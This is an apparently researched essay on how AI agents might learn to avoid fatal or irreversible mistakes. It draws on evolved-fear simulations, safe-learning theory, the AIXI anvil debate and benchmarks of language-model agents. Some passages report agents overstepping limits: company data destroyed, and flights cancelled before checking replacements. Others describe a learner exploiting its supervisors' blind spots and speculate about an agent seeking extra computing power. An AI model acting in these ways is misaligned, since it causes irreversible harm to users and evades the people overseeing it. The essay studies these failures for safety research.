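- **Birth.** Animals reproduce without mating, and more energy makes a birth more likely. Prey need roughly 20 to 30 units and predators 240 to 260.

At each step, an animal's reward is:

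r = w_eat n + 0.01 w_act m + 0.1 w_prey s_prey + 0.1 w_pred s_pred

Here n is the number of items or prey the animal has just eaten, and m is how hard it is pushing itself along, as a fraction of the maximum. The signal s_pred is 0 when the animal sees no predator and rises to 1 when one touches the front of its body. The signal s_prey does the same for prey. The four w values are the inherited weights. If w_pred is −20, a prey animal loses 2 units of reward for each step that a predator is touching its front, which amounts to fear. If w_pred is 20, it gains 2 units and will learn to approach predators.

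The first animals had weights close to zero. Each newborn inherited its parent's weights with random changes, mostly small but a few large. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for 10.24 million steps each, starting from different random numbers. Each run contained 473 to 501 generations of prey, or about 21,000 steps per generation. A round of learning took 1,024 steps, so there was time for about 20 rounds per generation.

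In three of the five runs, most prey evolved negative weights for predators, but in the other two, attraction to predators dominated. Kanagawa and Doya then varied the food supply and the width of the predators' mouths, which determines how easily they catch prey. In another set of runs, they replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. They left out runs in which a population went extinct.

| Condition | Runs included | Average prey | Average predators | What prey evolved |
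|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 of 5 | 349 | 23.1 | Mostly fear in three runs, mostly attraction in two |
| Small mouths | 5 of 5 | 398 | 23.5 | Weaker fear |
| Large mouths | 5 of 6 | 331 | 22.2 | Stronger fear |
| Less food | 5 of 6 | 375 | 18.5 | Much the same as standard |
| More food | 5 of 13 | 342 | 25.4 | Mostly attraction |
| Pitfalls, no predators | 5 of 7 | 424 | none | Attraction to pitfalls in all five |

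A split of three runs to two is weak evidence that selection favours fear on the whole. The comparison of mouth sizes is better evidence, because fear was stronger when predators were more dangerous. The excluded run with large mouths also suggests that deaths can select for fear. In that run, greedy predators starved after eating too many prey, and the prey's average weight for predators dropped sharply at about the same time. Kanagawa and Doya infer that the predators had eaten many of the prey that were less afraid of them.

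### Why some prey approached predators

In two of Kanagawa and Doya's runs, prey populations lasted for more than 400 generations with attraction to predators as the dominant trait. So at least in this simulated world, a population can survive without an innate fear of predators. Kanagawa and Doya had started from the idea that animals need this fear to survive, because they cannot learn from death.

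The researchers think these prey were safer in groups. In both runs, the prey also evolved a strong attraction to one another. In one of the other runs, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. Prey in one lineage were mostly attracted to predators and gathered in larger groups. Those in the other were more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. This fearful lineage became the larger of the two between 8 and 9 million steps.

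Grouping could explain why prey didn't need fear, but not why they would benefit from approaching predators. They may not have benefited. Since prey reproduce without mating, all four weights pass down together. A lineage with a useful attraction to other prey would spread even if its weight for predators was harmful, as long as the harm was smaller than the benefit of grouping. Alternatively, there may have been more food near predators because they had eaten the prey that would otherwise have taken it.

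The amount of danger also doesn't easily explain the results with extra food. These runs had more predators and fewer prey than the standard ones, yet most prey were attracted to predators. The results cover only the 5 of 13 runs without an extinction, so they may not show the typical effect of plentiful food.

Another difficulty is that the evolved fear penalizes prey only while they can see a predator. Prey see only a 120-degree arc in front of them, so the penalty stops when a predator leaves their view, even if it is close behind. Turning away is a sensible start to an escape, but it also ends the penalty while the danger remains. Kanagawa and Doya measured avoidance by how sharply prey turned, which doesn't distinguish escaping from merely ending the penalty. The success of the fearful lineage suggests that its response was useful, though its more solitary habits may also have contributed.

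### Why prey approached pitfalls

The pitfalls took 10 units of energy from any animal that touched them. This could kill an animal with little energy, but well-fed ones survived, some of them through three or four collisions. The animals had the same bodies as the prey in the other runs, but inherited a weight for seeing pitfalls instead of the one for seeing predators.

This weight became positive in all five surviving runs. If its sign were random, all five runs would agree about one time in 16. The result also has a plausible explanation. Food appeared at random places but collected around the pitfalls, probably because animals ate less of it there than elsewhere. An animal that went close could eat more and have more offspring. In the run that Kanagawa and Doya mapped, many animals died near pitfalls, but attraction still evolved.

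The gain in offspring apparently outweighed the deaths, as with bold animals that spread despite a higher risk of being eaten. Newborns therefore inherited an attraction to something that had killed many of their ancestors' relatives.

The attraction may also have helped newborns learn. Their networks were random at birth, and they received the food reward only when they ate. The reward for approaching pitfalls came more often and guided them towards places with food, much as the internal rewards in capture the flag guided agents towards a win. If this was the main benefit, the attraction might have been weaker in animals that inherited some knowledge of how to find food.

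Kanagawa and Doya instead conclude that active hunting probably played an important part in the evolution of fear, along with the predators' lethality and ability to multiply. But the pitfall runs changed all of these at once, because pitfalls stay still, don't multiply and often fail to kill. Pitfalls also have food around them. Any one of these differences, including the uneven food supply, might be enough to explain why fear didn't evolve. To isolate the effect of hunting, researchers could compare predators with equally deadly objects that drift at random. They could also keep food away from the pitfalls, or make the pitfalls fatal and leave everything else unchanged.

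Two of the seven pitfall runs ended in extinction, and the reported weights come only from the other five. If attraction to pitfalls helped cause the extinctions, looking only at the surviving runs would make that attraction seem less dangerous than it was.

The reward formula also had no term for lost energy, so collisions caused the animals nothing like pain. Evolution could change only how an animal responded to the sight of a pitfall, and the same weight applied whether the animal was feeding nearby or falling in. The visual signal was strongest on contact, so if the weight was positive, the signal gave the largest reward at the moment of impact. With a separate weight for energy loss, animals might have learned to feed around the edge without touching the pitfall.

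An animal cannot change its inherited weights during its life. So if food stopped collecting around the pitfalls, newborns would still find the pitfalls attractive and would get better at reaching them as they learned.

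## When past deaths predict a new danger

An inherited attraction to pitfalls helps an animal only while food keeps collecting around them. Every lesson from past deaths likewise depends on some connection between the old situations and the new one. Learning theorists have worked out what kind of connection is enough and what happens without one.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* poses the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which a robot is in a sealed room with two buttons. One gives a high reward at every step forever, and the other gives a low reward forever. The robot has pressed neither, and nothing in the room distinguishes them.

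No learning method can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding Hell here. Suppose a method presses the left button first with probability p. If the left button leads to Hell, the method fails with probability p. If the right one does, it fails with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more. More computing power makes no difference, because the robot has no evidence until it presses a button, and a wrong press can't be undone.

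Caution doesn't help either. In Kosoy's (2019) version, from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, one action keeps the agent where it is and gives it a reward of 1 per step, while the other traps it forever with no reward. In a second possible world, the two actions swap roles. A cautious agent has no way to tell which action is safe.

Some measures of performance hide this problem. One compares the agent's reward with the best it could still obtain from its current state. By that measure an agent in Hell does perfectly, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms guaranteed to do well by such a measure across broad classes of environments keep exploring, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

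Now suppose the robot has a record of past deaths. A thousand earlier robots stood in similar rooms, and every one that pressed the left button was ruined. This record is useful only if the new room works like the old ones. The robot can't learn that from the record, which would be the same even if someone had swapped the buttons in the new room. It needs a further assumption, such as that rooms that look alike work alike. The reply from many lives therefore always depends on its third premise, that the record applies to the dangers ahead.

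### Local generalization

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* turns "similar situations work alike" into a formula. It describes each situation by n numbers, which fix the distance between any two. Let π(s) be the action that the agent's mentor, such as a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle, would take in situation s, and let μ(s, a) be the chance that action a avoids a catastrophe there. Local generalization means that for any two situations s and s′:

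|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

The left side compares the mentor's action for the present situation with an action taken from another situation. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L, which sets how quickly knowledge from one situation becomes less useful in another as the distance grows. If L is 0.1 and two staircases are 0.2 apart, a robot that treats one like the other adds at most 2 percentage points to its risk.

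Whether the assumption holds depends on which numbers describe the situation. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing the spots by size alone would violate the assumption, but a better description would place them far apart. A description that includes the depth of the nearest drop could put an open lift shaft close to a staircase.

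The paper's agent has one component that learns to predict the mentor's action and another that checks whether the situation is familiar. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for an earlier situation, within a set distance, in which it asked for help and the mentor took the same action. If it finds one, it goes ahead, and otherwise it asks and copies the mentor. It also asks at random in some familiar situations, to keep its predictions accurate. The predictor makes few mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the harm each mistake can do.

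Over T steps, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and a logarithm. The number of questions it asks has the same bound. Because the exponent is below 1, the shortfall per step and the rate of asking both approach zero as T grows. The agent achieves this without resets and without observing its own rewards.

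For a run of one million steps, ignoring constants, the limit on questions is:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Exponent | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 201/202 | about 934,000 | 93% |

If only a robot's distance from the stairs matters, n is 1. Adding speed, load and the slipperiness of the floor raises it to 4. A camera picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 numbers, although the pictures a robot actually receives vary in far fewer ways. The agent has to ask for help in every region of the space of situations, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. With n at 10, the limit falls to one question in ten steps only when the run reaches 10^22 steps, which would take about 300 trillion years at one step per second.

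The safety guarantee weakens in the same way. Again ignoring constants, the limit on the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's is about 0.03 for a million steps when n is 1, and about 0.53 when n is 10. These are worst-case limits, and an agent might do much better where mistakes do less harm. But in a rich environment the theorem guarantees very little within any realistic time.

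Records from earlier lives could help, because the agent in the theorem starts with no data. The paper suggests that an agent with some initial data would not need to ask questions across the whole space. But records from earlier agents cover only the regions those agents visited. A death is also less informative than a mentor's answer, because it shows at most that one action was wrong, and there may be fifty others to choose from.

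The agent also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which means always knowing when it is somewhere unfamiliar. Machine learning researchers have not solved that problem, and prey that ignore the smell of a new predator fail in a similar way. The model also leaves out learning from near misses. The paper gives the example of a person who becomes more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning.

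### When a perfect mentor is not enough

Local generalization and a faultless mentor aren't enough to guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove this with a world in which every situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern.

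Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks for help in 1,000 of them. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it guesses wrong in about half. A wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But over a million steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would never have been in danger.

Plaut and colleagues show that for any agent that asks for help ever more rarely, there is some world of this kind in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as the run gets longer. The situations all come from the same distribution throughout, but there are too many independent facts to learn. A record of deaths in some sections would not help in the others.

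For their positive results, both papers therefore also assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern from a known, sufficiently limited class, so that answers in one place constrain answers elsewhere. Death data needs a similar structure. A hundred deaths could teach an agent a great deal if they all had the same cause, but very little about the next danger if each had a different cause.

### Asking without a measure of distance

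Kosoy avoids using distances by assuming a finite number of situations and a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser. The adviser never enters a trap, and in every situation has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses it has not yet ruled out. If the adviser would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent lets the adviser act instead.

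This agent can eventually outperform a mediocre adviser and approach the best possible performance, whereas the agent that relies on distances is only guaranteed to approach its mentor's performance. It also rarely hands over control. The number of times it does so grows roughly as the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is about 32 for a million steps, ignoring constant factors. But those factors include the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so a list of 100 hypotheses multiplies the figure by 1,000. Past deaths could shorten the list. But if the true danger isn't on it, the guarantee no longer applies.

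*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses new dangers more directly. Its agent considers the most probable worlds, taking enough of them for their total probability to reach a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the plan whose worst outcome across these worlds is best. If every plan could lead to zero reward for ever, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor act.

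Consider any event E that has never happened, such as a robot entering a lift shaft. For the true world, there is a counterpart that behaves identically until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can change the odds between the two. If β is high enough, the counterpart stays among the worlds the agent considers, so the agent either avoids causing E or leaves the decision to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that:

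probability that the agent never causes E first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

Here w is the true world's initial probability, and c is the counterpart's initial probability as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.99999.

In Martin and colleagues' cliff example, the agent kept its fear because it never jumped. Cohen and Hutter use the same effect as a safeguard, which works even for catastrophes that nobody has thought of or could describe. Earlier lives can help by raising w, and they suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, then using what the agent learns as its starting beliefs.

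The agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as disastrous ones, though, so it may refuse to use a new kind of fire exit until the mentor has used one. The true world must be among its hypotheses, and the calculations are intractable unless those hypotheses are very simple. The agent's need for the mentor eventually fades, but the proof puts no limit on how long that takes.

### What a clean record establishes

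Without a mentor, engineers may rely on a clean test record. Suppose an agent has completed N independent episodes without dying, and its chance of dying in each was p. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.3 per cent. That is weaker than it may sound, because an agent with that death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving another 1,000 episodes. To bound expected deaths in deployment at 0.01, engineers would need about 300 clean test episodes for every deployed one. The tests also have to use the finished policy, because an earlier version is a different agent.

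The bound holds only for situations from the same distribution as the tests. A million test episodes without a death give a bound of 3 deaths per million episodes. Suppose one deployed episode in 1,000 contains something absent from the tests, such as an open lift shaft. The tests put no limit on the death rate in those episodes, so the overall bound rises to about 1,003 per million. Ten times as many tests of the same kind would reduce it only to about 1,000.

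Test results are more useful if the danger was rare in the tests rather than absent. If no kind of situation is more than 1,000 times as common in deployment as it was in testing, the death rate can be at most 1,000 times as high, or 0.3 per cent in this example. Engineers can therefore gain more by adding a few unusual buildings to the tests than by repeating the usual ones, although they have to think of the unusual buildings first.

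### Avoiding a sign and understanding a cause

An agent may also be able to learn more from its existing record. A robot that relies on cue-based avoidance might stop at every staircase but still drive into a lift shaft.

Another robot might reason about the shaft. It is a machine with its computer inside its body. After a ten-metre fall, it would hit the ground at about 14 metres per second, and machines that hit the ground that fast usually break. If its computer broke, the robot could choose no more actions and so would earn no more rewards. This inference works even if no robot has ever died in a lift shaft. The evidence can come from dropped telephones and crashed cars, so there is much more useful data about death.

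The inference still relies on similarity, but it is similarity of causes. The robot can recognize shafts and staircases as similar because it understands falls. The inference is only as good as that understanding. If the robot doesn't know that a certain gas corrodes circuits, it may conclude that a cloud of the gas is safe to enter, when a crude aversion to unfamiliar smells would have kept it out. Quolls that attacked cane toads had neither a suitable aversion nor any knowledge of the poison.

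The most disputed step in the inference is from "machines break" to "I would break". People make this step easily, but critics of AIXI, an ideal learner, argue that AIXI cannot, and so may drop an anvil on itself.

### Eight deadly things and the ninth

In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia argues with Rob B, who presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own. Xia first suggests giving AIXI a scanner that reads its transistors, so that it can learn how its hardware works. Rob B replies that AIXI still wouldn't recognise that damage to the hardware could corrupt its memories. Xia then suggests having a person lower AIXI's reward slightly whenever it begins to lift the anvil, so that it would avoid anvils without needing to understand death. Rob B replies that this may work for a robot that can always stay well away from cliffs,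 but a mountain-rescue robot has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal.

Rob B adds that AIXI would learn to fear only the hazards that its programmers had foreseen. Xia answers that AIXI is best at generalising, so after meeting eight deadly things that hurt more as they came closer, it would predict the same of a ninth. Rob B accepts that AIXI is good at prediction but objects that it would be predicting what its programmers consider deadly rather than what is actually deadly. If it expects them to overlook an exotic danger, it expects no punishment and has no reason to stay away.

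Xia could reply that "reward falls when the hardware is at risk" is a much simpler rule than a model of the programmers' minds, and AIXI favours simple rules. If a program that models the programmers is 100 bits longer, AIXI initially considers it 2^100 times less probable. But programmers make mistakes, and each mistake is evidence for the longer program. If a typical mistake is 100 times as probable under the longer program as under the shorter one, 16 mistakes are enough to reverse the odds. So AIXI learns more about its supervisors' blind spots with more training. The Road Runner agent found such a blind spot by trial and error, and waited to be killed in a corner its guardian misjudged.

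A better defence would not depend on the programmers. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* pointed out that pain trains most people well enough to avoid suicidal mistakes, and that engineers could give AIXI sensors that lower its reward whenever its body is damaged. Bensinger replied that pain doesn't stop people from texting while driving or drinking too much. Sensors would still be better than a person with a button, but only for dangers that cause detectable damage before they kill.

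Rob B also objects that AIXI would notice the programmer's hand moving towards the button before each punishment, and infer that nobody would punish it when the programmer was away. It would then test this at the edge of the cliff and find that it was right. Sensors would answer this objection too, because AIXI would never be away from a sensor on the robot's own body.

Rob B still objects that AIXI would learn to fear only small, temporary punishments. Suppose that no punishment has ever taken away more than 10 units of reward, and AIXI sees a 1 per cent chance of finding 5,000 units at the bottom of the cliff. It then expects to gain an average of 50 units by jumping and to lose no more than 10. Xia proposes punishments that grow steeply towards the edge, so that AIXI expects an enormous one beyond it. Rob B concedes that this would prevent the jump if the expected punishment were about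 as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn. But it might also make fear dominate everything AIXI does, and it requires people to trick an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that would never come.

Xia's case here is stronger than Rob B allows, because if fear keeps AIXI from jumping, AIXI never runs the experiment that would disprove the fear. The trick only has to work before the first jump, but it has to work separately for every new kind of hazard, including those that give no warning as AIXI approaches.

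### Learning from a destroyed twin

Rob B also argues that AIXI cannot apply other agents' deaths to itself. People who see others die draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes themselves. But AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI itself, so he argues that even two identical AIXIs could never draw direct inferences from each other's computations to their own. In the comments, he distinguishes mistakes caused by too little data from those caused by wrong starting assumptions, and puts this one in the second group. If he is right, a record of other agents' deaths would not make AIXI safer, however long it was.

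Several commenters on *The Problem with AIXI* disagreed. One, matheist, imagined a room of identical machines with cameras and mirrors, each running AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs of limited length and running time. Another, cromulented, objected that the destruction of one machine doesn't end another's stream of inputs and is just one more observation to the survivor.

In response, matheist added a cable through which each machine could read the others' inputs and rewards. The simplest program that explained everything a machine observed might then treat that machine like the others. If an anvil fell on one of them, the others would read garbage from its cable and conclude that they should avoid anvils.

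People learn about death without observing their own, so a machine that has only seen others destroyed might too. Whether it applies the lesson to itself depends on which of two programs is simpler, one that applies the same rule to every machine or one that makes an exception for the observer. If the exception takes 10 extra bits to write, AIXI starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the common rule. Seeing other machines destroyed doesn't change those odds, however many are lost, because both programs predict it equally well.

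A commenter called Cyan thought the exception would make the program longer. Another, itaibn0, replied that every program AIXI gives much weight to must already single out one machine, since it has to predict that machine's inputs. This weakens Cyan's argument but doesn't defeat it, because a program that predicts AIXI's inputs from the state of its camera will predict noise or nothing once the camera is crushed, and needs extra instructions to predict anything else. Rob B countered that a program that can stop is longer than one that can't, but predicting a lasting stream of noise or zeros would deter AIXI just as well. Nobody in the discussion worked out the lengths of actual programs, so the question remains open.

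itaibn0 separately suggests a way to give the agent first-hand evidence. A single AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, AIXI can no longer see or act there. In the dialogue, Xia says that a good predictor that has seen the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 should expect 2 and then zeros. Rob B answers that AIXI's experience before a leap from a cliff would look nothing like that. It could look like that with ten machines. If each contributes equally to AIXI's reward, the reward might fall from 10 to 9 to 8 as machines are lost, and AIXI could reasonably expect zero after losing the last.

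AIXI would learn that losing machines is bad, whatever destroys them, so the lesson could apply to causes it has never encountered. It would still have to recognise that a new cause can destroy a machine, and that one event, such as a faulty update, might destroy all its machines at once.

### Harmless tampering

Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. According to a comment by the computer scientist Cole Wyeth on *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter thinks AIXI would form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, as people see their own hands when they write. In the dialogue, Xia proposes to help AIXI learn this by holding a magnet to one of its fuses, so that it sees its arm slow down, and then making many more changes that are only just safe. Rob B replies that tampering with AIXI's memory might make it forget the tampering.

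Wyeth later worked out a version of this idea in detail. AIXI's definition doesn't specify how it should behave after actions it would not have chosen. In the most obvious extension, AIXI acts like someone who takes over a video game from a clumsy friend. If a magnet moves its arm left when AIXI had chosen right, AIXI treats "left" as a poor choice by the previous player and learns nothing about magnets.

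Wyeth's alternative is for AIXI to ignore the record of its actions and work out from its past observations what it would have chosen at each step. It then calculates that it chose to move the arm right, while the camera shows the arm going left. It has to find something in the world that explains the difference, and the best explanation involves the magnet and the computer. After enough harmless experiments, AIXI should expect an anvil on the computer to disrupt its actions permanently and perhaps leave it with no reward. Wyeth proves that, if the tampering follows rules a program could compute, the modified agent does exactly as well as an ordinary AIXI would in a world whose rules include the tampering.

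The weakest step is the one from harmless tampering to destruction. In every experiment, the arm recovered once the engineers took the magnet away. An agent that only counted cases would conclude that such effects always pass. Rob B makes a similar point about punishments, which in AIXI's experience have always ended. AIXI needs to understand that an anvil, unlike a magnet, destroys a chip. It could learn this from other crushed electronics, or from engineers permanently disabling a few parts that it can do without.

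With that addition, the inference looks sound for any danger that works by breaking the computer. AIXI could learn from a burnt-out laptop that it should avoid fires, even if no robot had ever been in one. It learns from tampering which object its actions depend on, and it learns what would destroy that object from what happens to other objects.

The modified AIXI expects its choices to stop having their usual effects, but it still doesn't believe that they come from a computer. Wyeth thinks this expectation is probably enough for it to protect itself, given some early guidance from engineers. He is less sure what would happen in a real system, which could only approximate AIXI's calculations. Such a system might treat its own past errors as tampering and seek more computing power to prevent further errors.

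More directly, an agent can predict its own actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, one such agent, joint AIXI, can fail to learn even that each observation repeats its last action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses joint AIXI to illustrate what goes wrong with this approach. Wyeth and Hutter's proof doesn't settle how joint AIXI would do if it chose its own actions, because it might never produce the sequences on which it fails. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling its probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment.

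None of these repairs removes the need for relevant evidence. In the room with two buttons, an AIXI that fully understood its own fragility would still have to guess which one to press, unless it could find out what the buttons were connected to.

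## What happens when trained agents meet situations without a reset

Researchers have tested directly whether experience from earlier episodes helps an agent that gets only one attempt. Most of these tests use simulated robots and leave out death. Less controlled evidence has since come from companies, where some language-model agents have destroyed data that nobody could fully restore.

### One life in a changed environment

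*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced single-life reinforcement learning. Its motivating example is a rescue robot that has to fetch something from a collapsed building it knew before the disaster. The agent first trains in ordinary episodes, then has to complete the task once in a changed version of the environment, within 200,000 steps and without resets or human help. It can keep learning during the attempt.

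The obvious approach, fine-tuning, often failed. The agent continued with the algorithm and value estimates from its training, but the estimates were unreliable in unfamiliar states. Where they were too high, the agent moved further from the states it knew, and there was no reset to bring it back.

Chen and colleagues' method, QWALE, rewards the agent for returning to states like the good ones in its earlier data. A second network learns to tell earlier states from those of the current life, and estimates the probability q that the present state is an earlier one. The agent's reward r then becomes:

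r′ = r − log(1 − q)

A familiar-looking state with a q of 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the reward, while an unfamiliar one with a q of 0.1 adds only about 0.1. The algorithm gives more weight to earlier states with a high estimated value when it trains this network, so the bonus draws the agent towards the goal rather than towards just any state it has seen before.

| Task | What changed | Successes with fine-tuning | Successes with QWALE |
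|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to a target | The mug started in a new place | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Move a point across a plane | A strong wind blew sideways | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Run forwards | Hurdles stood in the way | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Close a microwave and a cabinet | Both were open instead of one | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

QWALE succeeded in 35 of its 40 runs and fine-tuning in 19. But none of the four changes introduced a new way to die, and the worst that could happen was running out of time. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and they modified the simulated runner so that it could get up after landing on its back.

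A fatal change would be a different test. The bonus for familiar states would tend to keep the agent away from a new danger in unfamiliar territory. But it would also draw a robot towards a landing that looked the same to the robot as it did in training, even though it had since lost its railing.

### Training without resets

*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) had earlier examined the effect of removing resets from training itself. In one task, an agent on a small grid had to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. Some agents were reset after each salad, or after 200 steps without one, while others lived a single very long life. On 100 new grids, the agents trained with resets solved 12 per cent of the tasks, and those trained without them solved none.

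The agents without resets often got stuck in corners or in areas with no ingredients. They could have walked out, but they had found too little reward to learn to do so. When ingredients appeared at new places more often during training, success without resets rose to 70 per cent on the original, unchanging test grids. Agents with both resets and a changing world reached 95 per cent. Co-Reyes and colleagues explain that a changing world acts like a soft reset, because it keeps presenting the agent with new situations. A changing world couldn't do this for a dead agent, but agents couldn't die in their tasks, and in another task being caught by a predator only reduced the agent's reward.

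Later work has made learning without scheduled resets more practical, usually by providing a substitute. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) let simulated robots choose when to reset. In many cases they did about as well as robots with predefined resets, and they reset less often when the reward penalty for resetting was larger. *ReBound* (2026) trained a real vehicle on a laboratory track, where a recovery policy got it moving again after each collision. Its driving improved substantially after about 600 episodes, and it later completed lap after lap without anyone repositioning it. Both methods require an agent that can still act after its worst mistake, as the vehicle could after each collision.

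Researchers have also tried to make one long life as informative as many short ones. In *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023) make an agent vary its path as widely as its body allows, and prove that it can learn within a single continuous attempt. Their guarantees depend largely on ergodicity, the property that one long path visits states in the same proportions as a large group of separate paths.

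This property no longer holds when agents can die. If each step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fall, a group of 1,000 robots taking one step each will lose about one robot, but a single robot taking 1,000 steps will probably fall before it finishes. After the fall it collects no more data, even if it had much left to explore.

Even when an agent lives one uninterrupted life in an experiment, researchers may have used information from other lives to design it. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that researchers may tune an algorithm's settings over complete lives, which an agent with only one life cannot do. They also note that a reset can replenish resources or rescue an agent from a bad position, which hides the link between its earlier actions and their consequences. They list ten properties that a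 continually learning agent should have, including lifelong memory and the ability to weigh risks. They know of no published test in which one agent showed all ten in a single life.

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that many deployed agents should never stop learning, partly because they will meet sequences of events that no finite training phase contained. Continual learning would help an agent after a mistake it survives, but when the agent first meets a fatal danger, it still has only what it learned in training. *REVERSAL-BENCH* comes closer to testing that case because it treats reversibility as an experimental variable.

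### Harm that outlasts the agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a database or an email account. These agents start with far more information about fatal mistakes than a simulated robot does, because the text they learn from includes accident reports, safety manuals and engineers' accounts of wiping the wrong server. Developers then train them on practical tasks, usually in environments that reset after each attempt.

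This restoration has limits. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so the system does this only periodically. Between other episodes it just returns to the home screen, and files that the agent changed may stay changed. Even a full reset cannot withdraw a post that the agent has published on social media. The developers regard these lasting changes as useful practice for the real world. But an agent learns to avoid leaving them only if they lower its own reward, and changes made in one episode may affect only the next.

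Little of a language model's training text is about what would destroy a language model, and the question seldom arises in practice. If someone shuts down one running copy, the model's parameters remain on the developer's servers, and another copy can start from them at once. But a deleted database doesn't come back when the agent restarts. The practical concern with these agents is therefore usually irreversible harm to the world rather than their own destruction.

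Such harm is easier to learn from than death because the agent's developer is still there afterwards, but that doesn't help the person who lost their data. *Designing for Doubt* adds that an early irreversible step can limit every later correction. A chatbot can qualify a wrong answer in its next sentence, but a caveat doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken.

### Whether agents stop in time

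Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. A careful agent would check for a window seat before cancelling. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed leading models take the irreversible step of cancelling first, then discover that there was no suitable seat and report the problem to a traveller who no longer had a flight.

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change makes acting wrong in the other. An agent that always acts gets no pair right, and one that acts at random gets at most a quarter. The best of 17 models got 59.5 per cent of pairs right, and 13 got less than half. Only about half of the pairs involved changing anything, so the scores measure general judgement more than the avoidance of irreversible harm. The 17 models are older than the latest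 ones, which have done much better on a related test.

In that test, reported in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents had a tool for an irreversible action. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations match that name. The researchers varied what the agent's search returned and ran 16 tasks of this kind on 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

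| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked about it separately, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of their runs. More reasoning helped at least one of them, gpt-oss-120b. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased how often it opened the second record from under 10 per cent of runs to over 90 per cent, and at high effort it acted in fewer than 5 per cent of runs. The newest models always opened a counted second record and then never acted.

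In the last row of the table, better judgement makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can't look up anything that distinguishes a world with one matching record from a world with two, it is equally likely to act before asking the user in both. The robot in the room with two buttons had the same problem. These agents can at least ask, but without a sign of trouble they would have to ask every time, even when there is only one reservation.

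Better tools can help agents tell which account is the right one. In a simulated shop, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then used a lookup that required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had with a single customer, provided the user knew the street and answered truthfully.

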